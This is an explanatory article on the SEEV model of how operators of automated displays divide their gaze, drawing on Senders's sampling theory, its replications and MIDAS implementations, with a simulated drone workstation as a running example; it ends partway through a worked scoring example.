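# SEEV and Related Models of Where Operators Look When Displays Are Automated

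## What does an operator of an automated display have to look at, and how is looking measured?

SEEV is a model from engineering psychology that predicts how a person divides their gaze among several displays. It uses four factors, which are the salience of each display, the effort of looking at it, the expectancy that something new will appear there, and the value of what it shows. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed it with colleagues in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to *In Honor Of… Christopher Wickens*, a profile by FABBS, a foundation that honours behavioural scientists. Automation complicates the prediction, because an operator who has an alarm on a gauge has less reason to look at the gauge.

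### A drone operator's workstation

*Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes a simulated control station for a military drone, modelled on the work of the US Army's Hunter and Shadow pilots. The station has one 19-inch screen divided into four windows. The top left window shows the picture from the drone's camera. Below it is a map of the 20-by-20-mile area, with a coordinate grid for navigation. A message box in the middle of the bottom row shows the coordinates of the next target and a question about it for 15 seconds at a time. The bottom right window has four gauges, one for each of four onboard systems. In each gauge, a white bar moves continuously up and down, taking 40 to 100 seconds per cycle. When a bar enters a red zone, that system has failed.

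The operator has three jobs. They fly the drone to each target, circle it, zoom the camera in and answer a question about it, such as what weapons are on the south side of the building. On the way there, they search the camera image for other targets, which are small and which they get no message about. Throughout, they are supposed to watch the gauges and report which system has failed and where the drone was when it happened. At the time, the Army used two pilots for each drone and hoped to have one pilot fly two or more, so it wanted to know how much one person could monitor.

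Watching the gauges is the obvious one of the three jobs to automate. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) kept the four windows and gave some pilots an audible alarm for system failures. They chose to automate this task partly because pilots generally give it lower priority than their other work, and partly because a gauge alarm has much in common with the conflict and collision alerts of ordinary aviation.

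The moving bars and their red zones are the raw data, which are the readings that the automation monitors and that the operator could still check directly. The alarm sound is an automated cue, meaning any signal a machine uses to point the operator towards something. A highlighted symbol on the map would be another. An alert is a cue that announces a possible problem, and in its simplest form it has only two states, on and silent.

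The alarm has to distinguish failures from normal operation using sensors that may themselves be wrong, so it eventually makes mistakes. A miss is a failure that the alarm doesn't signal, and a false alarm is a signal when nothing has failed. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation is correct, so an alarm that is correct on 18 occasions out of 20 has a reliability of 90%. That figure doesn't show whether the two errors were misses or false alarms. The difference matters to the operator because a miss leaves a failure unreported, while a false alarm interrupts the camera search, which is annoying but usually not dangerous.

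The designer can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold, which is the amount of evidence needed to set off the alarm. A low threshold catches nearly every failure but causes fairly frequent false alarms. Raising it makes false alarms rare but lets more failures go undetected. Designers have mostly chosen low thresholds, as Wickens and colleagues note, presumably because a missed failure can lead to the loss of an aircraft. An alerting system is false-alarm-prone if most of its errors are false alarms and miss-prone if most are misses. Two equally reliable systems can differ in this respect.

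### Trust, reliance and compliance

In this literature, trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Few drone pilots know how the alarm's software works, and fewer could check it in flight. According to *Trust in automation* (2004), a review, trust guides how much people depend on automation that is too complex for them to understand completely.

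What people do with an alarm is easier to observe than their attitude towards it. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, reliance and compliance. His example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* had earlier suggested, more tentatively, that the two might be dimensions of trust.

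A reliant drone operator assumes that the alarm will sound if anything goes wrong, so while it is silent they leave the gauges unchecked and have all their remaining attention free for the camera image and the map. A compliant operator stops searching the camera image when the alarm sounds and promptly turns to the gauges. "Reliance" often means any dependence on automation, but in what follows it has only Meyer's narrower sense.

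An operator can trust an alarm's silence without trusting its sound. If the alarm has never missed a failure but has given ten false alerts, its silence is still good evidence that all is well, so the operator can keep ignoring the gauges between alerts. But when it sounds again, the operator may well finish the current task before responding. A miss-prone alarm should have the opposite effect. Its sound nearly always means trouble and merits an immediate response, but its silence means less, so a careful operator will keep glancing at the gauges.

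In the simple theory, misses reduce reliance and false alarms reduce compliance. These effects may not be so separate, since an operator who has learned to doubt the alarm may come to doubt its silence as well. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* reports an experiment on this question.

Complacency means checking the automation less than is warranted. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, finds that it occurs when the operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The drone station fits that description well, since a pilot could search the camera images almost indefinitely. But an operator who relies on the automation is not necessarily complacent. If the alarm never fails, never looking at the gauges is sensible. Researchers disagree about how much checking is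 warranted.

### Why operators have to ration their gaze

Where operators look matters because they can't see the whole screen clearly at once. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a survey of eye-tracking research on driving, vision is sharpest in the fovea, the centre of the retina, which covers about 2 degrees of the visual field. Acuity is still fairly good out to about 5 degrees. The rest, more than 95% of the visual field, is the periphery. The screen of the drone station spanned 37 degrees, so the sharpest patch is roughly one eighteenth as wide as the display. The hidden targets in the later version of the task were only 1 to 2 degrees in size, so an operator more or less has to look straight at one to recognise it.

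Peripheral vision picks up a good deal, especially motion. A driver can notice a group of people at the kerb without looking at them but cannot tell who they are, because neighbouring objects in the periphery make each other hard to recognise. The drone's gauges are probably hard to monitor with peripheral vision, because their bars move all the time and enter the red zone gradually, so there is no sudden change to notice.

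The operator therefore samples the windows in turn. Human eyes jump to a new spot every 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, or 120 to 300 times a minute, and the operator has to divide these looks among the camera image, the map, the message box and the gauges. Psychologists describe foveal vision as a bottleneck because it can be directed at only one place at a time, so tasks that need it have to be done one after another.

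The alarm makes a sound because the operator can hear it wherever they are looking. Wickens and Dixon give the example of driving, where people can listen to a conversation reasonably well, but reading a transcript of it would compete with the road for their eyes. An audible alarm on the gauges therefore takes over some of the watching and uses hearing, which the other three windows leave mostly free.

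### From eye tracker to percentage dwell time

An eye tracker records where a person is looking, usually by filming their eyes. Some models are worn on the head and allow it to move normally, and others record from a distance, for instance from a car's dashboard. The output is a list of times, each with the coordinates of the point of gaze, commonly at 30 to 60 readings a second. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, head-mounted trackers are accurate to between a quarter and half a degree under good conditions, and remote ones to about one degree. Bad light, spectacles and large gaze angles make tracking worse, and some studies have lost between 10% and 50% of their data.

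Software then sorts the list into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a period in which the eyes hold steady on one spot, lasting from a fraction of a second to several seconds. A saccade is the fast jump between two fixations. The software needs a minimum duration for a fixation, which driving researchers have set anywhere from 50 to 333 milliseconds. They most often choose 100 milliseconds and rarely explain why. The minimum affects the average fixation duration, so it is risky to compare durations from studies that used different minimums.

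The next step, marking out areas of interest, matters more for studying how people divide their gaze. These are regions of the scene for which the researcher counts gaze separately. On the drone station they are the four windows. Other settings leave more choice, and studies of drivers have divided the inside of a car into as few as three areas and as many as eighteen. Each area also has to be big enough for the tracker to distinguish it from its neighbours. If the tracker has an error of one degree, a researcher could tell the gauges window from the map with some confidence, but might struggle to tell which of two neighbouring bars the operator was looking at.

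Percentage dwell time is the share of viewing time that the operator spends on one area of interest. If a pilot looks at the gauges for a total of 60 seconds in a ten-minute flight leg, the percentage dwell time on the gauges is 10%. This is the measure that SEEV predicts, and most of the evidence on the model comes in this form. (Studies differ on whether time in saccades counts, so small differences between laboratories do not mean much.)

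The percentage of time an operator spends looking at each area leaves out the order and timing of the looks. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) makes the point about timing in a discussion of airline pilots. For example, two drone operators might each spend 10% of a ten-minute flight looking at the gauges. One glances at them for a second in every ten, while the other studies them for the first minute and never looks again. Only the first is likely to catch a failure in the fifth minute without help from an alarm.

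Other measures record when operators look at each area and in what order. Neglect latency is the time between one look at an area and the next, and it would distinguish these two operators. Researchers can also measure how long the operator takes to look at the relevant display after an event. Transitions are moves from one area to another. With four windows there are twelve possible moves, and a transition matrix is a table that shows how often each occurs as a share of all moves. If 60 of an operator's 200 moves go from the camera image to the map, that cell of the table reads 0.3. A high figure there suggests that the operator is comparing the camera image with the map, though it does not prove it.

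These measures let researchers time Meyer's two concepts, reliance and compliance. Wickens and colleagues assessed reliance by how pilots split their gaze between the gauges and the other windows while the alarm was silent, and compliance by the delay between an alert and the pilot's first look at the gauges. All such measures record where the eyes pointed, but showing that the operator took in what was there requires further evidence.

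### What people do and what they should do

A descriptive model predicts what people do, while a prescriptive model sets out what they ought to do, given their goals and the way the system behaves. The two are easily confused because the same sentence, such as "the operator looks at the gauges every 20 seconds", can express either one, but they are tested against different evidence. If operators turn out to look every 40 seconds, the descriptive model is wrong, but the prescriptive model may still be right, since perhaps the operators should have looked more often. An argument that looking every 40 seconds is enough, for example because the bars move too slowly for anything to go wrong in less time, would count against the prescriptive model.

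SEEV's factors can be used both to describe where operators look and to judge where they should look, but they don't suit both purposes equally. How often something new appears on a display and how much it matters are good reasons to look there. Salience is a weaker reason because a flashing light draws the eye whether or not it marks anything important, so salience belongs mainly in a description of what people do. Effort is somewhere in between. Operators look less often at a display off to one side than they otherwise would, which can be a bad habit, but turning one's head does take time.

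Calling an operator complacent only makes sense relative to a prescriptive model of how often they should look. If an eye tracker shows that a pilot spent a tenth of their time looking at the gauges, judging whether that was too little requires an independent estimate of how often the gauges were worth checking. That estimate depends on how fast the bars can reach the red zone, how serious an undetected failure would be, and how often the alarm misses a failure.

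## How often should someone look at an instrument?

In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues published an early study of how often pilots check cockpit instruments, which recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing. They took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance, and the length of each look as a measure of how hard it was to read. According to *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), designers later used the results to put the most viewed instruments in the middle of the panel. But Fitts had no record of what the instruments showed, so nobody could tell whether pilots looked at a dial often because it mattered or because its needle moved a lot.

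John Senders, a human factors researcher, wanted designers to be able to calculate from the instrument itself how often a pilot should look at it, before anyone had flown the aircraft. SEEV's expectancy factor comes largely from his answer, as Eisma, Hancock and de Winter explain in *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (2020).

### Two looks per cycle

Senders borrowed the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from communication engineering. The movement of a pointer can be treated as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and its bandwidth, W, is the highest of those frequencies in cycles per second (Hz). According to the theorem, someone who reads the pointer at least 2W times per second can reconstruct its whole movement. With fewer than two readings per cycle, a fast wave and a slower one can pass through the same points, so the observer can't tell them apart. Eisma and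 colleagues illustrate this with a signal made of two waves, at 0.03 and 0.48 Hz. Readings taken 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 times a second gave the wrong curve, while one reading a second, just above 2 × 0.48, recovered the signal perfectly.

If an observer wants to know a pointer's position at every moment, and can read it only while looking straight at it, each look gives one reading. The observer therefore has to look at least 2W times a second.

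If one dial has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz and another has a bandwidth of 0.3 Hz, the slow dial needs 0.1 looks a second, or one every 10 seconds. The fast dial needs 0.6 looks a second, or about one every 1.7 seconds. So the observer should look at the fast dial six times as often as the slow one, whatever the dials measure.

Looks also take time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, multiplied the rate of looking by the duration of a look, D, to get the share of the observer's time that an instrument takes up:

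T = 2W × D

They expected D, the duration of each look, to grow with the precision of the reading, following D = K log₂(A/E) + C, where A is the size of the pointer's swings, E is the error the observer can accept, K is the time needed per bit of information and C is a fixed allowance for moving the eyes. If every look lasts 0.3 seconds, the slow dial takes up 3% of the observer's time and the fast one 18%. A designer can add up these shares for a whole panel. If the total exceeds 100%, no observer can keep up.

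The same arithmetic works for the drone station, where each of the four bars took 40 to 100 seconds per cycle. If each bar moved as a simple wave, its bandwidth was between 0.01 and 0.025 Hz, and the pilot would need to look at it once every 20 to 50 seconds. At 0.3 seconds a look, all four would take up at most 6% of the pilot's time.

Senders didn't believe that people look at dials at regular intervals, and he called his periodic model unrealistic. With several dials, the intervals would rarely fit together into one repeating sequence. He proposed a second version in which the observer picks each dial at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total bandwidth. For the two dials above, the probabilities are 14% and 86%. The average rates keep the same proportions, but the gaps between looks vary. This version also predicts that looks at fast dials will seem longer, because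 the observer will sometimes pick the same dial twice in a row and an eye tracker will count that as one long look.

### Watching for a limit

A more basic problem is that hardly anyone who monitors a gauge wants to reconstruct its movement. Drone pilots, for example, only need to know whether a bar has reached the red zone, a task Senders called check-reading. Senders and colleagues conceded this in 1966. The observers in Senders's first experiment were also check-reading, and they explained that the observers' looks followed bandwidth only because all the pointers swung equally widely and had equally distant limits. With unequal limits, the looks would not have been proportional to bandwidth. A pointer that never gets near its limit needs no looks, however fast it moves.

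For check-reading, Senders proposed that the time of the next look depends on what the observer saw at the last one. His example was a man reading on a lawn while an infant crawls near a swimming pool. The man looks up sooner if the infant was close to the edge or heading for it at the last look, or if it is an active infant. Of these three factors, only the infant's activity corresponds to bandwidth.

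Right after a look, the observer knows the pointer's position. The best guess then drifts back towards the pointer's average position, and the uncertainty grows. If the last reading was Y, the expected position after τ seconds is ρY, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the pointer's usual spread and ρ = sin(2πWτ)/(2πWτ) is the correlation between its position now and its position τ seconds later. Eisma and colleagues give the example of a pointer with W = 0.48 Hz and σ = 100°, last seen at 70°, with a limit at 100°. After 0.1 seconds it is probably still near 70°, and the chance that it is past the limit is 3.6%. That chance peaks at roughly 24% after 0.47 seconds. One of Senders's rules is to look again when the chance peaks, and another is to look as soon as it exceeds the level the observer considers acceptable.

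Bandwidth still matters in this model because W and τ appear only as a product. The same reading gives a peak after 0.75 seconds on the 0.3 Hz dial and after 4.5 seconds on the 0.05 Hz dial. The ratio is again six to one, which is why the simple theory works when the dials differ only in speed.

None of this accounts for some limits mattering more than others. Jaime Carbonell, who worked with Senders, included this difference in the 1960s by treating the instruments as a queue. Each instrument's risk is the penalty for letting it pass its limit multiplied by the probability that it has done so since the last look. Looking at an instrument resets its risk to zero, while the other risks keep growing. The best strategy is to look at the instrument with the highest risk. Suppose the fast dial has a 5% chance of being past its limit and a penalty of 10, while the slow dial has a 1% chance and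 a penalty of 100. The risks are 0.5 and 1, so the observer should look at the slow dial.

Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, tested both the sampling theory and Carbonell's queueing model on three pilots in a flight simulator, recording their eye movements with electrodes. They also noticed that in the cockpit, unlike in the laboratory, a pilot's control of the aircraft affects the needles. The more closely pilots control it, the smaller the deviations become, but the more often they may have to look. An instrument's bandwidth can therefore depend partly on who is flying. Carbonell's model did reasonably well in tests of this kind, but this study's sample was small, and the model has had little attention since.

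In his 1970 paper *On how often the supervisor should sample*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan modeled the tradeoff in looking at an instrument. A supervisor acts on the latest reading, and those actions get worse as the reading ages. Looking again gives a fresh reading but has a drawback, such as taking time away from another job. If this drawback reduces the benefit of the supervisor's actions by C per look, and the supervisor looks every T seconds, the average loss is C/T per second. The best interval gives the largest average benefit after subtracting this loss. For a slow process the interval is long, since an old reading stays useful. If fresh information is never worth C, the supervisor shouldn't look at all. According to Eisma and colleagues, nobody had tested this model with an eye tracker as of 2018.

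Carbonell and Sheridan both treat value, which Senders's original theory left out, as a reason to look. Carbonell multiplies it by the probability of trouble. In *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, Byrne and Kirlik (2004) ran a version of Senders's experiment in which the dials differed in value as well as bandwidth. Adding value and bandwidth predicted how long people looked at each dial better than multiplying them did, so people may not combine them as Carbonell's model recommends.

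The psychologist Neville Moray reviewed this work in 1986. Because bandwidth predicted looking so well in the laboratory, he suggested that the pilots in Fitts's landing study may have looked most at the instruments with the fastest needles, not the most important ones. He also thought it plausible that observers look again sooner when a pointer is near its limit. Neither idea could be tested on the old data, which had no record of where the needles were.

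### Senders's dials and their replication

Senders's first dial experiment, published in 1964, used five undergraduates and four dials with bandwidths (W) of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. The students spent an hour a day on 30 days pressing a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit on either side, while a film camera recorded samples of their eye movements. The rate of looking, in glances per second, fitted the line 0.05 + 2.44W with a correlation of 0.98. The slope is a little above the theoretical value of 2.

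When five high school students, each with at least ten hours of training, watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, the fitted line was 0.18 + 0.61W looks per second. The correlation was still 0.99, but the line was only about a quarter as steep. By this formula, our 0.05 Hz dial would get 0.21 looks per second, twice as many as necessary, and the 0.3 Hz dial would get 0.36 instead of the necessary 0.6.

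The bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments, so the theory requires the same 2.4 looks a second even with six dials. Something other than total bandwidth must have made the difference. One proposal is that people can read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the number of looks needed, from 2W to W, but the students could presumably see speed in both experiments. Senders suspected that the students forgot the state of the slowest dials and went back to check. Long glances may also have contributed. With six dials they lasted about half a second or more, and at that length 2.4 looks a second would take about 1.4 seconds of looking for every second available.

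Senders's six-dial experiment had only ten students. In 2018, Eisma and colleagues repeated it with 86 university students, using the same bandwidths and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second, compared with 12 for Senders's camera. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. The fitted line was 0.20 + 0.64W, almost identical to Senders's. Glances at fast dials also lasted longer, as Senders's random model had predicted.

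The close match is a bit suspicious, though, because Senders thought his theory applied only to practised observers. He reported that his students took about ten hours to settle into a stable scanning pattern. The students in 2018 had 20 seconds of practice with a single dial, yet they were already looking more at the fast dials in the first 15 seconds of a video. The slope rose only from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last.

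### Expecting change or seeing motion

People look more at dials that change quickly, but not necessarily because they expect change. On the expectancy account, they must learn which dials are fast and then direct their eyes from memory. Students who had barely seen the dials couldn't have learned much.

A simpler possibility is that participants saw the pointers move out of the corner of their eye. The slowest pointer turned at an average of 6° a second and the fastest at 44°, so pointers with higher bandwidth also moved faster. Senders had tried to rule this out by spacing the dials widely and using fine pointers. But in 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could distinguish dial settings 45° apart almost perfectly with the dial up to 40° from their line of sight. In the 2018 experiment, neighbouring dials were only about 11° apart.

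Eisma and colleagues used the 2018 recordings to compare where people looked with what the pointers were doing at the time. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45° away. They also looked more when the pointer was moving fast. On the rare occasions when a slow dial's pointer reached about 40° a second, it drew about as much gaze as the fast dials. A theory based only on average bandwidth can't explain this, because the slow dial's average bandwidth hadn't changed.

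Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, then removed peripheral vision. They showed 33 students seven six-dial videos from the earlier study, each shortened to 60 seconds. Each student watched every video twice, once normally and once with only a circle 8.3° wide visible around the point of gaze and the rest of the screen grey. The circle was big enough for one dial but too small for two. If learned expectations guided where people looked, hiding the rest of the screen should not have mattered much, because an expectation doesn't depend on seeing the other dials.

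The slope of glance rate against bandwidth averaged 0.47 with the full view and 0.095 with the window. The best student with the window had a slope of 0.34, still below the average without it. With the window, students caught 31.1% of threshold crossings, down from 46.8%. They also made longer glances, and a pointer's speed no longer affected whether they looked at it.

About a fifth of the effect on glance rate remained with the window. The share of time spent on each dial rose by 13.9 percentage points per hertz with the window and 33.6 without, so about two fifths of that effect remained. Part of this remaining effect probably arises because people stay longer on a dial when its pointer is close to its threshold.

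The window may exaggerate the role of motion because it hid the other dials completely, not just their movement, which gave the students less reason to leave the dial they were on. The task also left little room for expectancy to have an effect, because each one-minute video had a different arrangement and whatever a student learned about one was no use in the next. Even so, the slope for time on each dial rose between the first and last 15 seconds of a video, from 10.0 to 16.3 with the window and from 28.4 to 35.7 without it, which suggests some learning. Eisma and colleagues think that with hours of practice on one arrangement, people would rely more on what they had learned. Nobody has yet repeated Senders's 30 hours with peripheral vision blocked, so his claim about practised observers remains open.

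Byrne and Kirlik provide some evidence that learning matters. They weakened the link between a dial's bandwidth and its alarms, so that a fast pointer was a less reliable sign of trouble. This changed how quickly participants became skilled and how they distributed their looks. Motion alone wouldn't produce these changes, since a pointer moves the same way whether or not its movement predicts an alarm.

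It is also unclear whether peripheral motion should count as salience. Someone who notices a fast pointer near its limit has a good reason to look at it, unlike someone who notices a flashing light. They are acting on an expectation, though one formed a moment ago rather than over ten hours. The 2018 data support both interpretations. Fast pointers attracted gaze even when they were moving away from the threshold, which looks like capture by motion. Pointers near the threshold also attracted gaze, which suggests expectation, because nearness means nothing to someone who doesn't know the task.

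This is a difficulty for SEEV, which scores expectancy and salience separately. If a modeller uses bandwidth for expectancy on a display with moving pointers, the expectancy score will already include much of the effect of salience. Giving the fast pointers a high salience score as well counts the same motion twice. Eisma and colleagues call this overlap an inelegance of the model. They add that people may also assume that faster dials are more important, which would mix in value too.

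Mistaking the effect of visible motion for expectancy does little harm while the display stays the same, because people look at the fast dials either way. It matters when a designer changes the display. If digits replace a needle, the underlying quantity has the same bandwidth, but most of the visible motion is gone. A model that attributes the looking to expectancy will predict no change, and the window experiment suggests that this would be wrong, at least for people with little practice. The drone's slow gauges are a similar case, since the pilot has to remember to look at them. The laboratory dials mostly move much faster, so they are a poor guide to how well pilots remember to check slow gauges.

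### Where the dials are

The videos also varied the arrangement of the dials to test the effect of effort. In the easiest arrangement the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, and in the hardest they were in opposite corners, so following them took long eye movements. In 2018 the slope of glance rate against bandwidth was 1.00 for the easiest arrangement and 0.44 for the hardest. This means students looked at the fastest dial about four times as often as the slowest in the easiest arrangement, but less than twice as often in the hardest. The 2023 experiment found the same pattern with and without the window.

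The effect on performance was smaller. In 2018 the students caught 52.9% of the threshold crossings in the easiest arrangement and 48.1% in the hardest. They rated their effort almost the same despite the extra work, at 6.9 and 7.2 out of 10.

Factors other than effort probably contributed too. The slopes didn't fall steadily as the arrangements got harder, and the second hardest had a slope of 0.66, steeper than the three before it. Each video also had its own random pointer movements, which may explain some of the differences. People also tend to look at the middle of a screen. The top middle dial got 20% of all viewing time and the top right one 8.5%, though part of that gap arose because the top right position never held either of the two fastest dials. A dial in the middle is also closer on average to wherever the eyes are, which makes its motion easier to see, so the arrangement may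 have changed salience as well as effort.

The displays were about 31° wide and the students kept their heads on a rest, so they only had to move their eyes. When people also have to turn their heads, the effort may reduce how often they look by more than these experiments suggest.

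## How does SEEV predict where people look?

Bandwidth predicted looking well in Senders's laboratory partly because his dials differed in little else. The displays at a real workstation also differ in importance, position and conspicuousness, and SEEV has a term for each. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, write the descriptive model as a weighted sum:

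P(AOI) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(AOI) is the probability that the operator looks at a given area of interest. S, EF, EX and V are that area's scores for salience, effort, expectancy and value. The weights s, ef, ex and v express how strongly each property influences the operator's gaze. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking.

The scores describe the display, while the weights describe the person looking at it. If a novice and a veteran pilot face the same flashing light in the same cockpit, S is the same for both. If the light distracts the novice more, the novice has a larger s.

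Byrne and Kirlik estimated the weights for expectancy and value in their dial experiment, in which 15 students earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for each alarm they caught, depending on the dial. For five students, faster pointers reliably meant more alarms, and both bandwidth and value influenced how long they looked at each dial. For another five, the link between speed and alarms was looser (a correlation of 0.75), and the weight for value was indistinguishable from zero. For the last five, the link was so weak (0.25) that they had stopped using bandwidth by the end, and only value still had a measurable weight. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a weight estimated in one task may not carry over to another.

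Wickens and his colleagues think salience and effort pull the eyes away from the best scanning pattern, so they expect training to shrink the weights on those two terms, s and ef. Byrne and Kirlik report that Wickens's group left both terms out when it tested the model on well-trained pilots.

Salience is also hard to score. A display with a very conspicuous warning may get fewer looks between warnings, presumably because the operator can count on noticing the warning. Gore and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning salience to events instead of displays, so a cockpit display is salient only while it shows an alert.

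The equation leaves out habit and context, two other influences that Wickens has described. Pilots learn habitual scanning patterns, such as returning to a central instrument between looks at the others. Context affects a driver who sees the person in the car ahead talking on a phone and will probably watch that car more closely. A modeller could include context by raising the expectancy score for that car, but habit doesn't fit any of the four terms.

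### What operators ought to look at

The prescriptive version of SEEV leaves out salience and effort. It goes through the operator's tasks one at a time, multiplies three numbers for each, and adds up the results:

P(AOI) = sum over tasks of (bandwidth × relevance × priority)

Bandwidth is how often new information for a task arrives, relevance is how much an area helps with the task, and priority is how important the task is. If an area serves two tasks, both are counted. In the descriptive model, value is relevance times priority, so an operator who gave no weight to salience or effort would behave much as the prescriptive model recommends.

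It is not fully settled whether the prescriptive version of SEEV should include effort. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say this version leaves out salience and effort, but the formula they print subtracts an effort term for each task. The term may be a mistake, but including it is defensible because turning the head takes time.

### Adding or multiplying

Gore and colleagues add expectancy and value. Byrne and Kirlik, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos, give a version that multiplies them:

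P(AOI) = sS − efEF + (exEX × vV)

Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, multiply by salience as well. Their formula is S × EX × (R × P) − EF, where R is relevance and P is priority.

Whether a modeller adds or multiplies expectancy and value matters most when one of them is zero. Suppose a drone's backup generator is switched off but its gauge still flickers, so the gauge has an expectancy of 3 and a value of 0. Adding gives a score of 3, so the model predicts that the pilot will keep looking at a useless gauge, whereas multiplying gives 0 and predicts that the pilot will ignore it. Similarly, a reading that matters a great deal but can't change during the flight has an expectancy of 0 and a value of 3, so it scores 3 by adding and 0 by multiplying.

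Multiplying expectancy by value is clearly better for advising operators where to look, since nobody should spend time on information that is worthless or never new. It is less obviously better for describing where people actually look. A flickering needle attracts the eye whether or not it matters, and a nervous pilot may check a reading that can't have changed.

Multiplying also makes it risky to round a small number down to zero. Fire in flight is very rare, so a modeller who has to choose between "none" and "low" might score its expectancy as "none". The fire indicator would then drop out of the predicted scan, however deadly a fire would be. Carbonell's queueing model also multiplies, but it uses the actual probability and penalty, so a tiny chance of disaster still counts.

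Experiments have so far favoured adding, though not decisively. In Byrne and Kirlik's dial study, adding fitted all six sets of gaze data better than multiplying did. It explained a statistically significant part of the variation in five sets, compared with three for multiplying. Multiplying tends to exaggerate the differences between displays. For example, six of the students had a fastest dial that was also the one worth 8 points. Its bandwidth times its value was 32, out of a total of about 42 for all four dials, so if looking time were proportional to this product, the dial should have received about three quarters of the students' looking time.

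But none of their dials had a value or a bandwidth of zero, so the experiment didn't test the case in which the two versions differ most. Wortelen, Lüdtke and Baumann (2013), in *Simulating Attention Distribution of a Driver Model*, tried both versions in a simulated driver and also found that the additive version matched human drivers better. But they concluded that their data did not necessarily count against the multiplicative version.

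### Putting numbers on the factors

Modellers can rarely measure all four factors directly, so they usually rely on rankings. They list the tasks and displays in a matrix, and an expert ranks the cells by importance. In a cockpit, for example, flying the aircraft comes before navigating, which comes before communicating. The modeller then assigns the smallest whole numbers that preserve the order, a method called the lowest ordinal algorithm. Communicating gets 1, navigating 2 and flying 3, and tied items get the same number.

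Cassavaugh and colleagues used this method in a simple model of drivers, with three areas of interest. They set salience to 1 everywhere and effort to 0, which left three ranks to multiply:

| Area | Relevance | Priority | Expectancy | Product | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 82% |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Dashboard | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6% |

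Each share is a product divided by the total, 33. Adding expectancy to value instead of multiplying them would have given scores of 12, 4 and 3 from the same ranks, and the road ahead's predicted share of gaze would have been 63%.

Ranking is attractive because an expert only has to decide which of two things matters more, and the modeller has little room to adjust the numbers until the model fits. However, ranks don't show how much more one thing matters than another. Flying the aircraft is surely more than three times as important as talking on the radio, but ranks can't represent that.

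Gore and colleagues used finer scales when they built SEEV into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates a person working at a set of displays. The user rates expectancy for each display as none, low, moderate or high, and the program converts these ratings to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1. The ratings can differ with the phase of flight. During a steady descent, the altimeter needle keeps moving but at a constant rate, so the pilot learns little from each look and the altimeter's expectancy is low.

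MIDAS calculates value from a matrix of tasks and displays. In one example, the pilot's task of avoiding collisions has an importance of 0.8, and maintaining speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The left window gets 0.34 by the same method, while the main flight display and the navigation display get 0.08 each. If avoiding collisions had no importance, both displays would be more valuable than either window.

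MIDAS can calculate effort itself because it stores the location of every display. It divides the angle between the display the pilot is looking at and the next one by 90 degrees, with a maximum score of 1. A move across the whole 37-degree screen of the drone station would score only about 0.4, while a move to an overhead panel could score 1. Cassavaugh and colleagues define effort more broadly to include the operator's current mental workload, which does not depend on distance.

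The MIDAS user rates the salience of each event from 1 to 4. A change with no increase in brightness gets 1, a change that also brightens gets 2, one that brightens and moves gets 3, and repeated flashing gets 4. Modellers can also compute salience from the image. Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues (2009), in *N-SEEV*, extended SEEV with elements of a model by Laurent Itti and Christof Koch, which finds the spots in a picture that contrast most with their surroundings in colour, brightness and orientation. Computed salience doesn't depend on the modeller's judgement, but it takes no account of what the operator is looking for.

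Asking ordinary operators for the numbers seems to work less well. Cassavaugh and colleagues asked experienced drivers to rate pictures of vehicles and signs for a second, more detailed model of traffic at intersections, but the resulting scores predicted gaze no better than random ones. The researchers suspect that people can't accurately report what holds their attention.

### A worked example

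Take the drone station again, without an alarm and without the message box. The numbers here are invented. The pilot has three tasks, which are navigating (priority 3), searching the camera image for targets (priority 2) and watching the onboard systems (priority 1). Each window serves one task, with a relevance of 1, so the value of the map is 3, that of the camera image is 2 and that of the gauges is 1. The camera image changes the most, so its expectancy is 3, while the map and the gauges get 2 each. Multiplying expectancy by value gives:

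- camera image: 3 × 2 = 6
- map: 2 × 3 = 6
- gauges: 2 × 1 = 2

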